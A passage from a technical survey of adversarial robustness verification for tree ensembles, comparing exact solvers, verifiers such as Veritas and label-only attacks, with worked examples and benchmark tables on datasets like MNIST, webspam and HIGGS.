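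### The mixed-integer program

Their exact method describes the ensemble as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. General-purpose solvers exist for such programs. Each distinct split has a binary variable for its outcome, and each leaf has a variable for whether the input reaches it.

For the worked ensemble, let p₁, p₂ and p₃ equal 1 if x₁ is at most 0.60, 0.62 and 0.90 respectively, and 0 otherwise. Let q₁ and q₂ do the same for x₂ at 0.55 and 0.57. The solver minimises r under these constraints:

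- **Order of the thresholds:** p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ p₃ and q₁ ≤ q₂, because any x₁ that is at most 0.60 is also at most 0.62.
- **One leaf per tree:** A1 + A2 = 1, B1 + B2 + B3 = 1 and C1 + C2 + C3 = 1.
- **Leaves that match the splits:** A1 = p₃, B1 = p₁, B2 ≤ p₂ ≤ 1 − B3, C1 = q₁ and C2 ≤ q₂ ≤ 1 − C3.
- **A wrong label:** −1.5·A1 + 1.5·A2 + B2 + C2 ≥ 0.
- **Distance:** 0.10(1 − p₁) + 0.02(1 − p₂) + 0.28(1 − p₃) ≤ r and 0.05(1 − q₁) + 0.02(1 − q₂) ≤ r.

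The distance constraints add up how far each feature must move. x₁ must rise by 0.10, then another 0.02, then another 0.28 to pass its three thresholds. For ℓ2, the program uses squared distances and minimises their sum over the features.

The solver first lets the split variables take fractional values, which makes the problem easy to solve. An input can then be half in leaf B1 and half in B2, which adds half of Tree B's +1 to the sum. Together with all of Tree C's +1, this brings the sum to zero at r = 0.05. This is a valid lower bound on r*, but only half the true value.

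The solver then branches on a variable, meaning it tries each of its whole-number values. If p₁ = 1, the sum is at most −0.5, so this branch contains no wrong label. If p₁ = 0, x₁ must move by at least 0.10. The small box is exactly this far away, so r* = 0.10.

One branching step is enough here, but large models may need very many. Kantchelian and colleagues trained a model of 1,000 trees, each up to six levels deep, to resist changes to a few features. The solver was still branching after a day on a six-core machine, so they reported the best solutions it had found after an hour, which are only upper bounds on r*. In tests by Chen and colleagues, solving the fractional relaxation alone took about as long as the exact method on the larger models and gave much looser bounds.

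### Lower bounds from ignoring overlaps

For a single tree, Chen and colleagues compute the distance from x₀ to the box of every leaf whose label differs from that of x₀, and take the smallest. This needs no solver and takes time proportional to the size of the tree. In principle, the same method works for an ensemble, because one large tree could represent all of its boxes. The ensemble in the worked example would need a tree with 12 leaves, but the number of leaves can grow exponentially with the number of trees.

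For ensembles, Chen and colleagues fix a radius ε and ask whether any input within it has a different label. They draw a graph with a vertex for each leaf whose box comes within ε of x₀, and connect two leaves of different trees if their boxes overlap. A valid tuple is a clique, a set of vertices all connected to one another, with one vertex from each tree. If the original label is −1, the verifier has to find the clique with the largest sum of leaf values. If that sum is negative, no input within ε has a different label. A binary search over ε then gives r*.

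Finding the best clique is still hard in general, though it takes polynomial time if the number of features is small and fixed. The verifier saves time by ignoring some of the overlap constraints. In its simplest form, it adds up the largest reachable leaf value from each tree, whether or not those leaves overlap. This sum is at least as large as the true maximum, so a negative sum proves the radius is safe, but a positive sum does not prove that the label can change. The verifier therefore gives a lower bound on r*.

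In the worked ensemble, the simple sum is −1.5 + 0 + 1 = −0.5 at a radius of 0.10. Just above 0.10, leaf B2 becomes reachable and the sum rises to +0.5, so the lower bound is 0.10. This bound equals r* because the leaves that give the largest sum overlap.

If we change Tree C so that it gives +1 only when x₁ is also at most 0.55, leaves B2 and C2 no longer overlap, the small box disappears, and r* rises to 0.40. The simple sum still counts both +1s, so the lower bound stays at 0.10.

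To tighten the bound, the verifier merges trees into small groups. It lists the overlapping combinations of leaves within each group and treats each as a single leaf with its own box and value. If it merges Trees B and C, the best combination is worth only +1, because B2 and C2 do not overlap. With Tree A's −1.5, the sum stays at −0.5 until the strip is within reach, so the lower bound rises to 0.40, the new r*.

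With more trees, the verifier can merge the groups again, level by level, until a single group remains and the bound is exact. Each level accounts for overlaps that the previous one ignored. The lists can grow exponentially, but stopping at any level still gives a valid lower bound. In tests on a 20-tree model, the bound reached r* after enough levels. The method also accepts any box of permitted inputs in place of the region within ε, so a tester can hold some features fixed, as Zaro did for network traffic.

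### Veritas

Merging tightens a bound in coarse steps. With groups of two, 400 trees allow at most nine levels, and each takes much more computation than the one before. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) introduced Veritas, which builds leaf tuples one tree at a time and always extends the most promising tuple.

A partial tuple's score is the sum of the leaf values chosen so far plus the largest value each remaining tree could add from a leaf that overlaps the current box. The true total can never exceed this score, so the highest score among the unfinished tuples is an upper bound on the ensemble's output. When the search first picks a tuple to extend that is already complete, that tuple is the best possible.

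At a radius of 0.12 in the original worked ensemble, the search starts with A1, the only reachable leaf of Tree A. Adding B1 gives a score of −1.5 + 0 + 1 = −0.5, and adding B2 gives −1.5 + 1 + 1 = +0.5. The search therefore adds B2, then C2, and reaches the small box without exploring B1 further. In the modified ensemble, C2 no longer counts once the tuple contains B2, so both scores are −0.5, which already proves that no label change exists within 0.12.

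A search that always follows the highest score can take a long time to complete a tuple. Veritas can therefore give less weight to the values that the remaining trees might add, which favours tuples that are closer to completion. It then gradually increases the weight, since the tuples it completes early may not be the best. If one of these tuples has a wrong label, its box contains an adversarial input, which gives an upper bound on r*. With a binary search over the radius, Veritas can tighten both the lower and upper bounds on r*.

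Devos and colleagues compared Veritas with the clique-based verifier on an MNIST model that had 50 trees of depth 5 for each digit. They ran 1,260 searches for the nearest image that the model would label as a chosen wrong digit. In 99% of them, Veritas proved that its lower bound was optimal. Whole-number pixel values made this easier, because the upper and lower bounds only had to be close enough to leave one possible value. Veritas also reached the clique-based verifier's best bound faster in 98% of the bound calculations, and more than 1,000 times faster in 59%.

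Veritas was also tested on harder generated problems with up to 500 trees, in which the permitted inputs could cover most of the input space. It found the exact answer to three to five times as many of these as the clique-based verifier did, but on some it still had to stop with a gap between its bounds.

### Other norms

The ℓ∞ norm suits these methods because it treats features independently. If x₁ moves by 0.10, x₂ can also move by 0.10 without increasing the size of the perturbation. Under ℓ1 and ℓ2, every change to one feature leaves less room for the others. In *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) worked out how this affects the difficulty of exact verification for ensembles of trees and of decision stumps, which are trees with a single split.

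| Model | ℓ∞ | ℓ0 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and other finite norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tree | linear time | linear time | linear time |
| Sum of stumps | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Sum of deeper trees | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

A sum of stumps splits into a separate function for each feature. For ℓ∞, Andriushchenko and Hein find the worst value of each function within ε of the original feature value and add them up. For ℓ0, it is enough to rank the features by how much each could change the sum and take the top few. The worked ensemble is also a sum of stumps, because each of its trees splits on only one feature. Tree B, for example, equals one stump that adds 1 above 0.60 and another that subtracts 1 above 0.62.

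In ℓ2, choosing which thresholds to cross resembles the knapsack problem. Each crossing uses up some of the permitted distance and changes the sum, and the attacker wants the largest total change that fits within that distance. Wang and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete for stumps by reducing knapsack to it. They also give a faster method that rounds the distances and yields a lower bound on r*.

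For deeper trees, they extend the clique-based verifier. The worked ensemble shows why merging is even more useful here. In ℓ2, leaves B2 and C2 are 0.10 and 0.05 from x₀, so both are within reach at a radius of 0.105. The simple sum is then positive, although r* is about 0.112. Grouping Trees B and C lets the verifier compute the distance to the box that the two leaves share. That distance is about 0.112, so the box is out of reach and the radius of 0.105 is safe.

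This ranking of the norms is about worst cases and does not predict how long a solver takes on real models. On the boosted MNIST model that Zhang and colleagues attacked, the exact method averaged 375 seconds per image in ℓ∞ but 32.5 seconds in ℓ2.

### Running times

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues timed LT-Attack and the exact method on boosted trees, and included the clique-based verifier for comparison. These are the average times per input in ℓ∞.

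| Dataset | Trees | LT-Attack (upper bound) | Clique-based verifier (lower bound) | Mixed-integer program (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 4 | 0.001 s | 0.002 s | 0.013 s |
| diabetes | 20 | 0.002 s | 0.91 s | 0.084 s |
| ijcnn | 60 | 0.007 s | 6.3 s | 6.6 s |
| covtype | 160 | 0.038 s | 4.2 s | 10 min |
| HIGGS | 300 | 0.036 s | 13 s | 52 min |
| MNIST | 400 | 0.24 s | 9.4 s | 375 s |

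On small models, a tester may as well compute r* exactly, since the exact method took only seconds per input even on the 60-tree model. On HIGGS, LT-Attack was about 87,000 times faster than the exact method, which Zhang and colleagues could run on only 50 inputs. LT-Attack was also faster than the label-only attacks, so a tester who has the trees and wants an upper bound gains no time by using labels alone. Sign-OPT, for example, took 3.7 seconds per image on MNIST.

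The number of trees does not reliably predict the exact method's running time. The method took eight times as long on the HIGGS model as on the MNIST model, which has more trees. Running time also depends on the type of ensemble. On HIGGS, the method took 52 minutes for the boosted model but 21 seconds for a random forest with the same number and maximum depth of trees.

A later study, *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025), also used a mixed-integer program but found that boosted ensembles seemed easier to verify than forests. However, the researchers tuned the depth and number of trees separately for each training method, and they note that they cannot tell how much of the difference comes from model size. Verification took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds depending on the dataset, and the time grew exponentially with model size.

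A tester who has to check thousands of inputs can reuse what earlier searches found. Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) observed in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* that adversarial examples for a given ensemble tend to change the same few features. On MNIST and webspam, a dataset of spam web pages, fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the adversarial examples. Their method first holds the rarely changed features fixed, which removes many branches from the trees and makes the search faster. Any adversarial example for this smaller ensemble is also adversarial for the full one. If the first search finds none, the full ensemble may still have one, so the method searches that as well.

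This made the mixed-integer program and Veritas on average 7.7 times, and up to 35 times, faster at deciding whether an adversarial perturbation exists within a chosen size. The quick search may not find the smallest perturbation. In the worked ensemble, for example, a search that held x₂ fixed would return 0.40.

### Ensembles built for verification

Another way to avoid the hard cases is to train ensembles that don't contain them. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues do this in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) by keeping the thresholds of different trees far apart. They call an ensemble large-spread for perturbations of size k if any two thresholds that split the same feature in different trees are more than 2k apart. A perturbation can move a feature by at most k in either direction, so it can cross thresholds of only one tree on that feature. Attacks on different trees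 therefore change different features and cannot interfere with each other.

The original worked ensemble is large-spread for any k below 0.14 because the closest x₁ thresholds in Trees A and B, 0.62 and 0.90, are 0.28 apart. This spread is another reason the simplest clique-based bound was exact for that ensemble. In the modified ensemble, Tree C's x₁ threshold of 0.55 is 0.05 from Tree B's threshold of 0.60, so the condition holds only for k below 0.025.

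The 2023 method applies to forests in which each tree has one vote. For each tree, the verifier finds the smallest perturbation that changes its vote. It then sorts the trees by the size of this perturbation and checks whether the attacker can change enough votes to win a majority, starting with the smallest perturbations, without exceeding the total perturbation allowed. For m trees with N nodes in total, this takes time of order N + m log m in any of the norms.

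In boosted models, some trees affect the sum more than others, so a small change to the input may barely shift it while a larger one shifts it a great deal. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, show that verification in ℓ∞ still takes linear time, with the verifier adding up the worst reachable leaf of each tree. For ordinary ensembles, the same sum gives only a lower bound on r*. In the other norms, the attacker again faces a knapsack problem, and verification remains NP-hard even for large-spread models. Calzavara and colleagues solve the knapsack problem with an algorithm that works on whole numbers, rounding distances in the attacker's favour where necessary. The verifier may therefore reject a robust input, but it never accepts one whose prediction an attacker could change.

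To train such models, the 2023 method prunes an ordinary forest until its thresholds are far enough apart. The 2024 method changes LightGBM's training procedure so that each new tree avoids thresholds too close to those of earlier trees. Training may stop early if no permitted thresholds are left. Calzavara and colleagues nevertheless report that the boosted models were accurate enough for practical use, and that verifying them was up to 100 times faster than verifying standard boosted models with existing methods.

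The restriction tightens as k grows. If features run from 0 to 1 and k is 0.1, thresholds in different trees must be more than 0.2 apart, so at most five trees can split on the same feature. With 30 features, the ensemble could have at most 150 trees, and it could reach that number only if each tree split on a single feature.

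## How far label-only upper bounds lie above the true minimum

On small tree ensembles, the upper bounds from label-only attacks have been within a few percent of r* on average. On larger ones, they have been several times r*, and sometimes dozens of times r*. Most of the evidence here comes from two studies, published in 2019 and 2020, that ran attacks and an exact solver on the same boosted trees. Their figures also show that comparing attack distances can give a badly wrong estimate of how much more robust one model is than another. Distances are in ℓ∞ unless stated otherwise, with every feature scaled to [0, 1].

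### OPT beside the exact distances

In their verification paper, Chen and colleagues measured the average robustness of boosted models for nine datasets. OPT gave an upper bound, the mixed-integer program gave r*, and their own clique-based verifier gave a lower bound. They averaged over 500 test inputs, but the mixed-integer program was so slow on four of the models that its averages there, marked with an asterisk, cover only 50.

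| Dataset | Lower bound | Exact r* | OPT's upper bound | Lower bound ÷ r* | Upper bound ÷ r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 0.208 | 0.210 | 0.221 | 0.99 | 1.05 |
| diabetes | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.064 | 0.86 | 1.3 |
| ijcnn | 0.026 | 0.030 | 0.047 | 0.87 | 1.6 |
| covtype | 0.022 | 0.028* | 0.058 | 0.79 | 2.1 |
| MNIST, 2s and 6s only | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.152 | 0.81 | 2.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.012 | 0.014* | 0.048 | 0.86 | 3.4 |
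| HIGGS | 0.0022 | 0.0028* | 0.015 | 0.79 | 5.4 |
| MNIST | 0.011 | 0.011* | 0.070 | 1.00 | 6.4 |
| webspam | 0.0005 | 0.00076 | 0.027 | 0.66 | 36 |

On webspam, changes of less than 0.1% of a feature's range were enough on average for a spammer to succeed, while OPT's results suggest that at least one feature typically has to change by nearly 3%.

On all nine datasets, the verifier was faster than OPT, and its lower bound was closer to r* than OPT's upper bound. On webspam, the verifier took 0.4 seconds per input and OPT took 5.8. A tester who has the trees and wants a quick estimate of r* would therefore have done better with the verifier. Solving the mixed-integer program with fractional values allowed gave a looser lower bound, between an eighth and a third of r*.

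### Sign-OPT, HopSkipJump and the attacks that see more

A year later, Zhang and colleagues ran other attacks on the same nine pretrained models. Two of the researchers had also worked on the verification paper, so the two studies are not independent. The table shows each attack's average perturbation as a multiple of r*. An asterisk again means the exact average covers 50 inputs.

| Dataset | Features | Sign-OPT | HopSkipJump | Cube | LT-Attack |
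|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| diabetes | 8 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| breast-cancer | 10 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| ijcnn | 22 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| HIGGS* | 28 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| covtype* | 54 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| webspam | 254 | 16 | 29 | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| MNIST, 2s and 6s only | 784 | 7.4 | 4.3 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST* | 784 | 12 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| MNIST* | 784 | 13.9 | 8.4 | 4.0 | 2.1 |

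The bounds from the two label-only attacks, Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump, were at most 3 times the true minimum on the five datasets with up to 54 features, and at least 4 times the true minimum on the four with 254 or more. The effect of the number of trees is less clear. The HIGGS model has 300 trees and the webspam model has 100, but the bounds for webspam were far looser. More features make it harder to estimate a good direction from a few hundred labels, which may explain the pattern, but nine models are too few to rule out other causes.

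The upper bounds from LT-Attack, which uses the trees' internal structure, were never more than about 2.2 times the true minimum, though LT-Attack and Cube also had more starting points than the label-only attacks.

Newer label-only attacks sometimes gave looser bounds than older ones. On MNIST, OPT's average bound was 0.070, compared with 0.195 for Sign-OPT and 0.117 for HopSkipJump. On webspam, Sign-OPT's average bound was tighter than OPT's, at 0.013 compared with 0.027. Both studies report running times instead of query counts, so some of these differences may reflect how long each attack ran.

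The gap also depends on the norm. In ℓ2, the exact method was fast enough to cover 500 MNIST inputs, and the average r* was 0.043. Sign-OPT averaged 1.20 and HopSkipJump 1.45, or 28 and 34 times as much. In ℓ1, Zhang and colleagues ran everything on the same 50 inputs, and Sign-OPT's average on MNIST was 22.8 when r* was 0.207, a ratio of 110. This is probably because ℓ1 adds up all the changes, so every pixel the attack alters unnecessarily increases the distance. Spread over 784 pixels, 22.8 is about 0.03 per pixel. On ijcnn, which has 22 features, Sign-OPT's ℓ1 average was 1.25 times r*.

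### What the averages leave out

For the four datasets marked with an asterisk in each table, the exact average covers only 50 inputs, while the attacks' averages cover 500. The two studies show roughly how much this matters, because they computed exact averages for the same models on different samples. They got 0.011 and 0.014 for MNIST, and 0.0028 and 0.004 for HIGGS. With the lower MNIST figure, Sign-OPT's average would have been about 18 times the exact average instead of 14. Both studies solved 500 webspam inputs exactly, so the webspam ratios don't have this problem.

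A ratio of averages also differs from an average of ratios. Suppose two inputs have r* of 0.001 and 0.099, and an attack finds perturbations of 0.011 and 0.101. The averages are 0.050 and 0.056, so the ratio of averages is 1.12. But the attack's perturbation is 11 times r* on the first input and 1.02 times r* on the second, so the average ratio is about 6. Inputs with a large r* dominate the published ratios, which are therefore a poor measure of how well an attack does on the most fragile inputs.

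### Training trees to resist small changes

Researchers often use attacks to compare models, especially to check whether a new training method has made a model more robust. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduced one such training method for single trees, forests and boosted trees.

An ordinary training algorithm chooses each split by how well it separates the training examples. If many examples lie close to the threshold, a small change in their features can move them to the other side. The robust method assumes that an attacker can move each example by up to ε on every feature, so any example within ε of the threshold might end up on either side. It scores each possible split by the worst outcome the attacker could cause, and picks the split with the best score.

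Finding the exact worst outcome would take too long, because the number of ways to assign the nearby examples doubles with each additional example. For boosted trees, the method therefore tries only four possibilities: leave the nearby examples where they are, move them all left, move them all right, or switch each one to the other side. It uses the lowest of the four scores.

In the paper's example of ten points, a split on one feature classifies eight correctly, but small changes could make all ten wrong. A split on the other feature gets only seven right, but no attack can lower that number.

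### How much robustness the training added

The training paper reports how much the average OPT distance grew on eleven datasets. It doubled on webspam and grew 5.2-fold on MNIST. The researchers had exact distances (r*) for only five of the datasets, because the solver ran out of time on webspam and HIGGS and their version of it handled only two classes. On all five, r* grew more than the OPT distance. The largest difference was on the MNIST 2s and 6s, where the OPT distance grew 2.4-fold and r* grew 4.9-fold.

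The verification paper reports most of the missing exact distances, because it covers ordinary and robustly trained models for nine datasets. Dividing each robust model's average distance by the ordinary model's gives these gains.

| Dataset | Gain by OPT | Gain by exact r* | OPT ÷ r*, ordinary model | OPT ÷ r*, robust model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ijcnn | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| covtype* | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
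| breast-cancer | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| diabetes | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| HIGGS* | 1.5 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| MNIST, 2s and 6s only | 2.6 | 5.5 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST* | 3.2 | 6.5 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| webspam | 1.8 | 20 | 36 | 3.2 |
| MNIST* | 5.2 | 24 | 6.4 | 1.4 |

On webspam, OPT's average rose 1.8-fold, from 0.027 to 0.048, while r* rose about 20-fold, from 0.00076 to 0.015. On MNIST, the gain was 5-fold when measured by OPT and 24-fold when measured by the exact method. By these ratios, the training method improved robustness far more than its inventors could show at the time.

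### Why the attack got the comparison wrong

If an attack overestimated r* by the same factor on both models, the factor would cancel out and the gain would be right. In general:

exact gain = gain by attack × (attack ÷ r* on the ordinary model) / (attack ÷ r* on the robust model)

For webspam, this gives 1.8 × 36/3.2, or about 20. On all nine datasets, OPT's bounds were looser for the ordinary model, so they understated the gain.

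The worked ensemble is an extreme case. Its r* is 0.10, while the modified version from the previous section, which has no small box, has an r* of 0.40. A label-only search that misses the box returns 0.40 for both versions, so its results show no gain in robustness.

Attack distances can also overstate the gain from robust training. The training paper also tested single decision trees, and on breast-cancer OPT's distances were 9% too high for the ordinary tree and 15% too high for the robust one. The measured gain was therefore 2.8-fold, while the true gain was 2.7-fold. A tester who knows only the attack distances can't tell whether they overstate or understate the gain.

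Label-only upper bounds can also mislead comparisons between different kinds of ensemble. For the MNIST 2s and 6s, Chen and colleagues trained an ordinary forest and an ordinary boosted model, each with 1,000 trees. Over 100 inputs, OPT's upper bounds averaged 0.180 for the forest and 0.168 for the boosted model, so the two looked about equally robust. The true minimums averaged 0.121 and 0.064, which means the forest was almost twice as robust.

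The 2020 results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that tighter attacks give better comparisons. These are the gains from robust training as measured by each method they ran.

| Method | webspam | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST, 2s and 6s only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 3.6 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| HopSkipJump | 1.9 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Cube | 6.7 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| LT-Attack | 17 | 10 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
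| Exact method | 19 | 19 | 5.8 | 4.8 |

The webspam figures for Cube and LT-Attack are rough, because the paper gives their distances on the ordinary model to only one significant digit.

The samples also differ, and two models' averages are reliably comparable only on the same inputs. The averages for ordinary models cover at most 500 inputs, while the attacks on robust models covered up to 5,000. This makes little difference for the four datasets above, where a second set of exact averages for the robust models is almost the same. For ijcnn, however, the robust model's exact average is 0.036 on one sample and 0.022 on another, compared with 0.031 for the ordinary model, so whether robust training appears to have helped or done harm depends on the sample.

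### Ratios, differences and larger models

Subtracting the averages gives a different result from dividing them. OPT's distance rose by more than r* did on seven of the nine datasets, so it overstated the increase, though usually not by much. On webspam, OPT's distance rose by 0.021 and r* rose by 0.014. On MNIST, the increases were 0.297 and 0.253.

Which measure is more useful depends on the question. If an attacker can change each webspam feature by 0.01, the ordinary model's average r* of 0.00076 implies that at least 92% of the test inputs are vulnerable. OPT's average of 0.027 does not show this, so the large relative error on the ordinary model matters more here than the nearly correct difference.

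Attack distances can also be a poor guide to how adding trees affects robustness. In the training paper, OPT's average on ordinary MNIST models rose from 0.033 with 20 trees to 0.072 with 200, and Chen and colleagues conclude that models with more trees are generally more robust on that dataset. But the later exact averages for the ordinary MNIST model were only 0.011 and 0.014. The 20-tree model's average r* could be anything up to 0.033, so robustness may have risen, stayed the same or fallen. Running the exact method on the smaller models too would settle this.

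### Are thin boxes to blame?

OPT may have been so loose on ordinary models because their nearest misclassified boxes are often very thin. Robust training may remove many of these boxes. For example, tree B in the worked ensemble gives +1 only in an interval 0.02 wide. With ε = 0.05, an attacker could move every training example out of that interval, so a robust training method would gain little by creating it, whereas an ordinary method might create it to fit a few examples. Neither study reports how wide the nearest misclassified boxes were, so this is only a hypothesis.

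*Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect evidence. It defines a glitch as a place where the output swings one way and back again as a single feature increases slightly. For a classifier, this means three nearby inputs differ in one feature and the middle one gets a different label from the other two. The small box in the worked ensemble produces a glitch at x₂ = 0.56, where the label goes from −1 to +1 and back as x₁ passes through 0.60 and 0.62.

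They searched for glitches near test inputs in five pairs of the 2019 models. For three of the pairs, they used the same search radius, 0.004, on both models:

- On webspam, they found 72 glitches in the ordinary model and none in the robust one.
- On ijcnn, they found 31 in the ordinary model and 34 in the robust one.
- On the MNIST 2s and 6s, they found none in either.

The webspam and ijcnn results fit the hypothesis. On ijcnn, the counts were similar and OPT was about equally loose on both models. The digits result does not fit, because OPT was twice as loose on the ordinary model. However, the search radius of 0.004 is small compared with that model's average r* of 0.057, so the search would have missed boxes that are thin but wider than the radius, and most boxes at a typical distance from the input.

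The webspam counts are hard to reconcile with the exact distances. If r* averages 0.00076, at least 81% of inputs have a label change within 0.004. Chandra and colleagues sampled 100 inputs for each of the model's 99 listed features, or about 9,900, but report label changes near only 125. Their inputs or scaling may have differed from those in the 2019 study, which weakens the only clear support for the hypothesis.

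A simpler explanation may be that OPT misses the best solution by a similar distance on both models, which makes the proportional error much larger on the model with the smaller r*. OPT's average exceeded r* by 0.026 on the ordinary webspam model and by 0.033 on the robust one. Such gaps could arise without any thin boxes, for example if the attack has too few queries to find a good direction. Researchers could test the two explanations by measuring the boxes that contain the exact solutions and checking whether OPT's queries skipped over them.

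### Proving a gain from both sides

A tester can establish that one model is more robust than another without solving either exactly, by combining an attack with a verifier:

lower bound (robust) / upper bound (ordinary) ≤ exact gain ≤ upper bound (robust) / lower bound (ordinary)

The bounds from OPT and the clique-based verifier put the webspam gain between 0.4-fold and 96-fold, so they don't prove that the robust model is better. For MNIST, they prove a gain of between 3.6-fold and 33-fold. The two methods prove an improvement in average r* on five of the nine datasets.

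LT-Attack narrows these ranges considerably. Zhang and colleagues report its averages beside lower bounds for the same 500 inputs. On webspam, the gain is at least 7-fold, even after allowing for rounding. On MNIST, it is between about 9-fold and 27-fold, so OPT's 5-fold estimate was too low, whatever the exact solver would have found on the remaining inputs. The bounds now establish an improvement on seven datasets, but narrowly fail to do so on ijcnn and covtype.

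### Exact comparisons since 2025

Zaro's 2026 study of intrusion detectors compares attacks on newer models with an exact solver, but the attacks used scores and split thresholds, not just labels. An earlier section gave the results when each feature could change by up to 0.5, the largest limit. At 0.2, which Zaro considers more realistic, the forest and the XGBoost model each detected 99.7% of malicious flows under attack. The solver gave slightly higher true rates, 99.8% to 99.9% for the forest and 100.0% for XGBoost. The same mismatch appeared for XGBoost at 0.5.

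This close agreement is little evidence of how tight the attack's distances would be. The solver found only 55 successful evasions across all runs and both sizes of change, so even a weak attack would have had few to miss. Zaro also reports whether a flow can evade detection within a fixed limit, not the smallest change needed to evade it. Rajhans and Khawarev ran a label-only attack on trees in 2026, but they compare it with other attacks instead of with r*. The large ratios from 2019 and 2020 therefore describe particular attacks, with particular settings, on one set of XGBoost models. Repeating the measurement with current attacks and a fixed query budget would show how far those ratios still apply.

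## Categorical, whole-number and linked features

The attacks and verifiers described so far mostly treat each feature as a number that can take any value. Tree ensembles are usually used on tabular data, where some columns hold categories or whole numbers, some are outside the attacker's control, and some are computed from other columns. An attack that ignores these constraints can return an input that could never occur. The size of that perturbation is still an upper bound on r*, but the smallest change an attacker could make in practice may be much larger.

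### The constrained minimum

The constrained minimum is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label and leaves the input valid:

constrained minimum = min ‖δ‖ such that f(x₀ + δ) ≠ y₀ and x₀ + δ is valid

Every perturbation that meets both conditions is also a candidate for r*, so the constrained minimum cannot be smaller than r*:

lower bound on r* ≤ r* ≤ constrained minimum ≤ size of any valid adversarial perturbation

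A radius proved safe for all inputs is therefore safe for valid inputs too. An invalid adversarial input, however, gives an upper bound only on r*, not on the minimum distance when the search is restricted to valid inputs.

Suppose the worked ensemble has a third column, s, which must equal x₁ + x₂, and a fourth tree that gives −1 if s is above 1.1 and 0 otherwise. At x₀, s is 1.0, so F(x₀) is still −1.5. An attack that treats s as a free column can submit (0.601, 0.551, 1.0), where F = −1.5 + 1 + 1 + 0 = +0.5. The label changes, and r* is still 0.10 in ℓ∞.

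But 0.601 and 0.551 add up to 1.152. With the correct total, the fourth tree subtracts 1 and the label returns to −1. The same happens everywhere in the small box, because x₁ + x₂ is always above 1.15 there. The nearest valid point with a changed label is therefore in the strip, and the constrained minimum is 0.40, four times r*.

A tester also has to decide whether computed columns count towards the distance. If they don't, the strip is 0.40 away in ℓ2. If they do, raising x₁ by 0.40 also raises the total by 0.40, which gives a distance of 0.57. The attacker can reduce this to 0.49 by lowering x₂ by 0.20, so that the total rises by only 0.20.

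### Whole numbers and categories

If a tree splits a count at 3.5 and the original value is 3, bisection finds a label change at just over 3.5, a distance of 0.5. But a count must be a whole number, so the smallest valid change is 1. If the wrong label occurs only between 3.2 and 3.8, no valid count produces it.

Many models represent a category with one column per possible value, putting a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others (one-hot encoding). Replacing one category with another changes two columns by 1 each, so the change has size 1 in ℓ∞, about 1.41 in ℓ2 and 2 in ℓ1. An attack that ignores the encoding can lower the active column from 1 to 0.49. This crosses a threshold at 0.5 with a change of size 0.51 in all three norms, but the resulting record belongs to no category.

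Rajhans and Khawarev encoded each protocol, service and connection state in the UNSW-NB15 network data as a number, so their attacks could produce a value halfway between two protocols. The numbering also makes some protocols look closer together than others for no good reason.

One remedy is to repair the input after the attack. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents AURORA, a testing tool that runs five attacks with and without this repair. The repair rounds numbers where necessary and, for each categorical feature, sets the column with the largest value to 1 and the rest to 0. Like correcting the total in the example, this can restore the original label, so the attack's success should be judged by the label of the repaired input.

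AURORA also gives less weight to implausible inputs when it computes a model's robustness score. According to Silva and colleagues, it applies the extra penalty for broken rules only when an input is further from the original than a chosen threshold, so an invalid input close to the original can count in full. That may be acceptable in an average score, but a bound on the constrained minimum has to exclude invalid inputs entirely.

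### What scaling does to a distance

Multiplying a column and all its thresholds by ten changes distances but leaves every prediction of a tree ensemble unchanged, because each split still separates the same inputs. If x₂ in the original worked ensemble is multiplied by ten, reaching the small box takes a change of 0.10 in x₁ and 0.50 in x₂, which is an ℓ∞ distance of 0.50. The strip, at 0.40, becomes the nearest region, so r* rises from 0.10 to 0.40.

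The exact comparisons in the previous section used features scaled to run from 0 to 1. Rajhans and Khawarev instead divided each feature by its standard deviation. Suppose incomes run from 0 to 1,000,000 with a standard deviation of 40,000. A change of 0.1 is then 100,000 on the first scale and 4,000 on the second. The first scale also depends heavily on extreme values, since a single very high income makes every other change small on that scale.

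In a standardised yes/no column, changing a 0 to a 1 is a change of at least 2 standard deviations. This is because the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of rows with the value 1, and this is at most 0.5. Rajhans and Khawarev allowed changes of at most 0.30 standard deviations, so none of their attacks could move a yes/no column to its other valid value. The same problem affects a column with the values −1, 0 and 1, where each step is at least 1 standard deviation.

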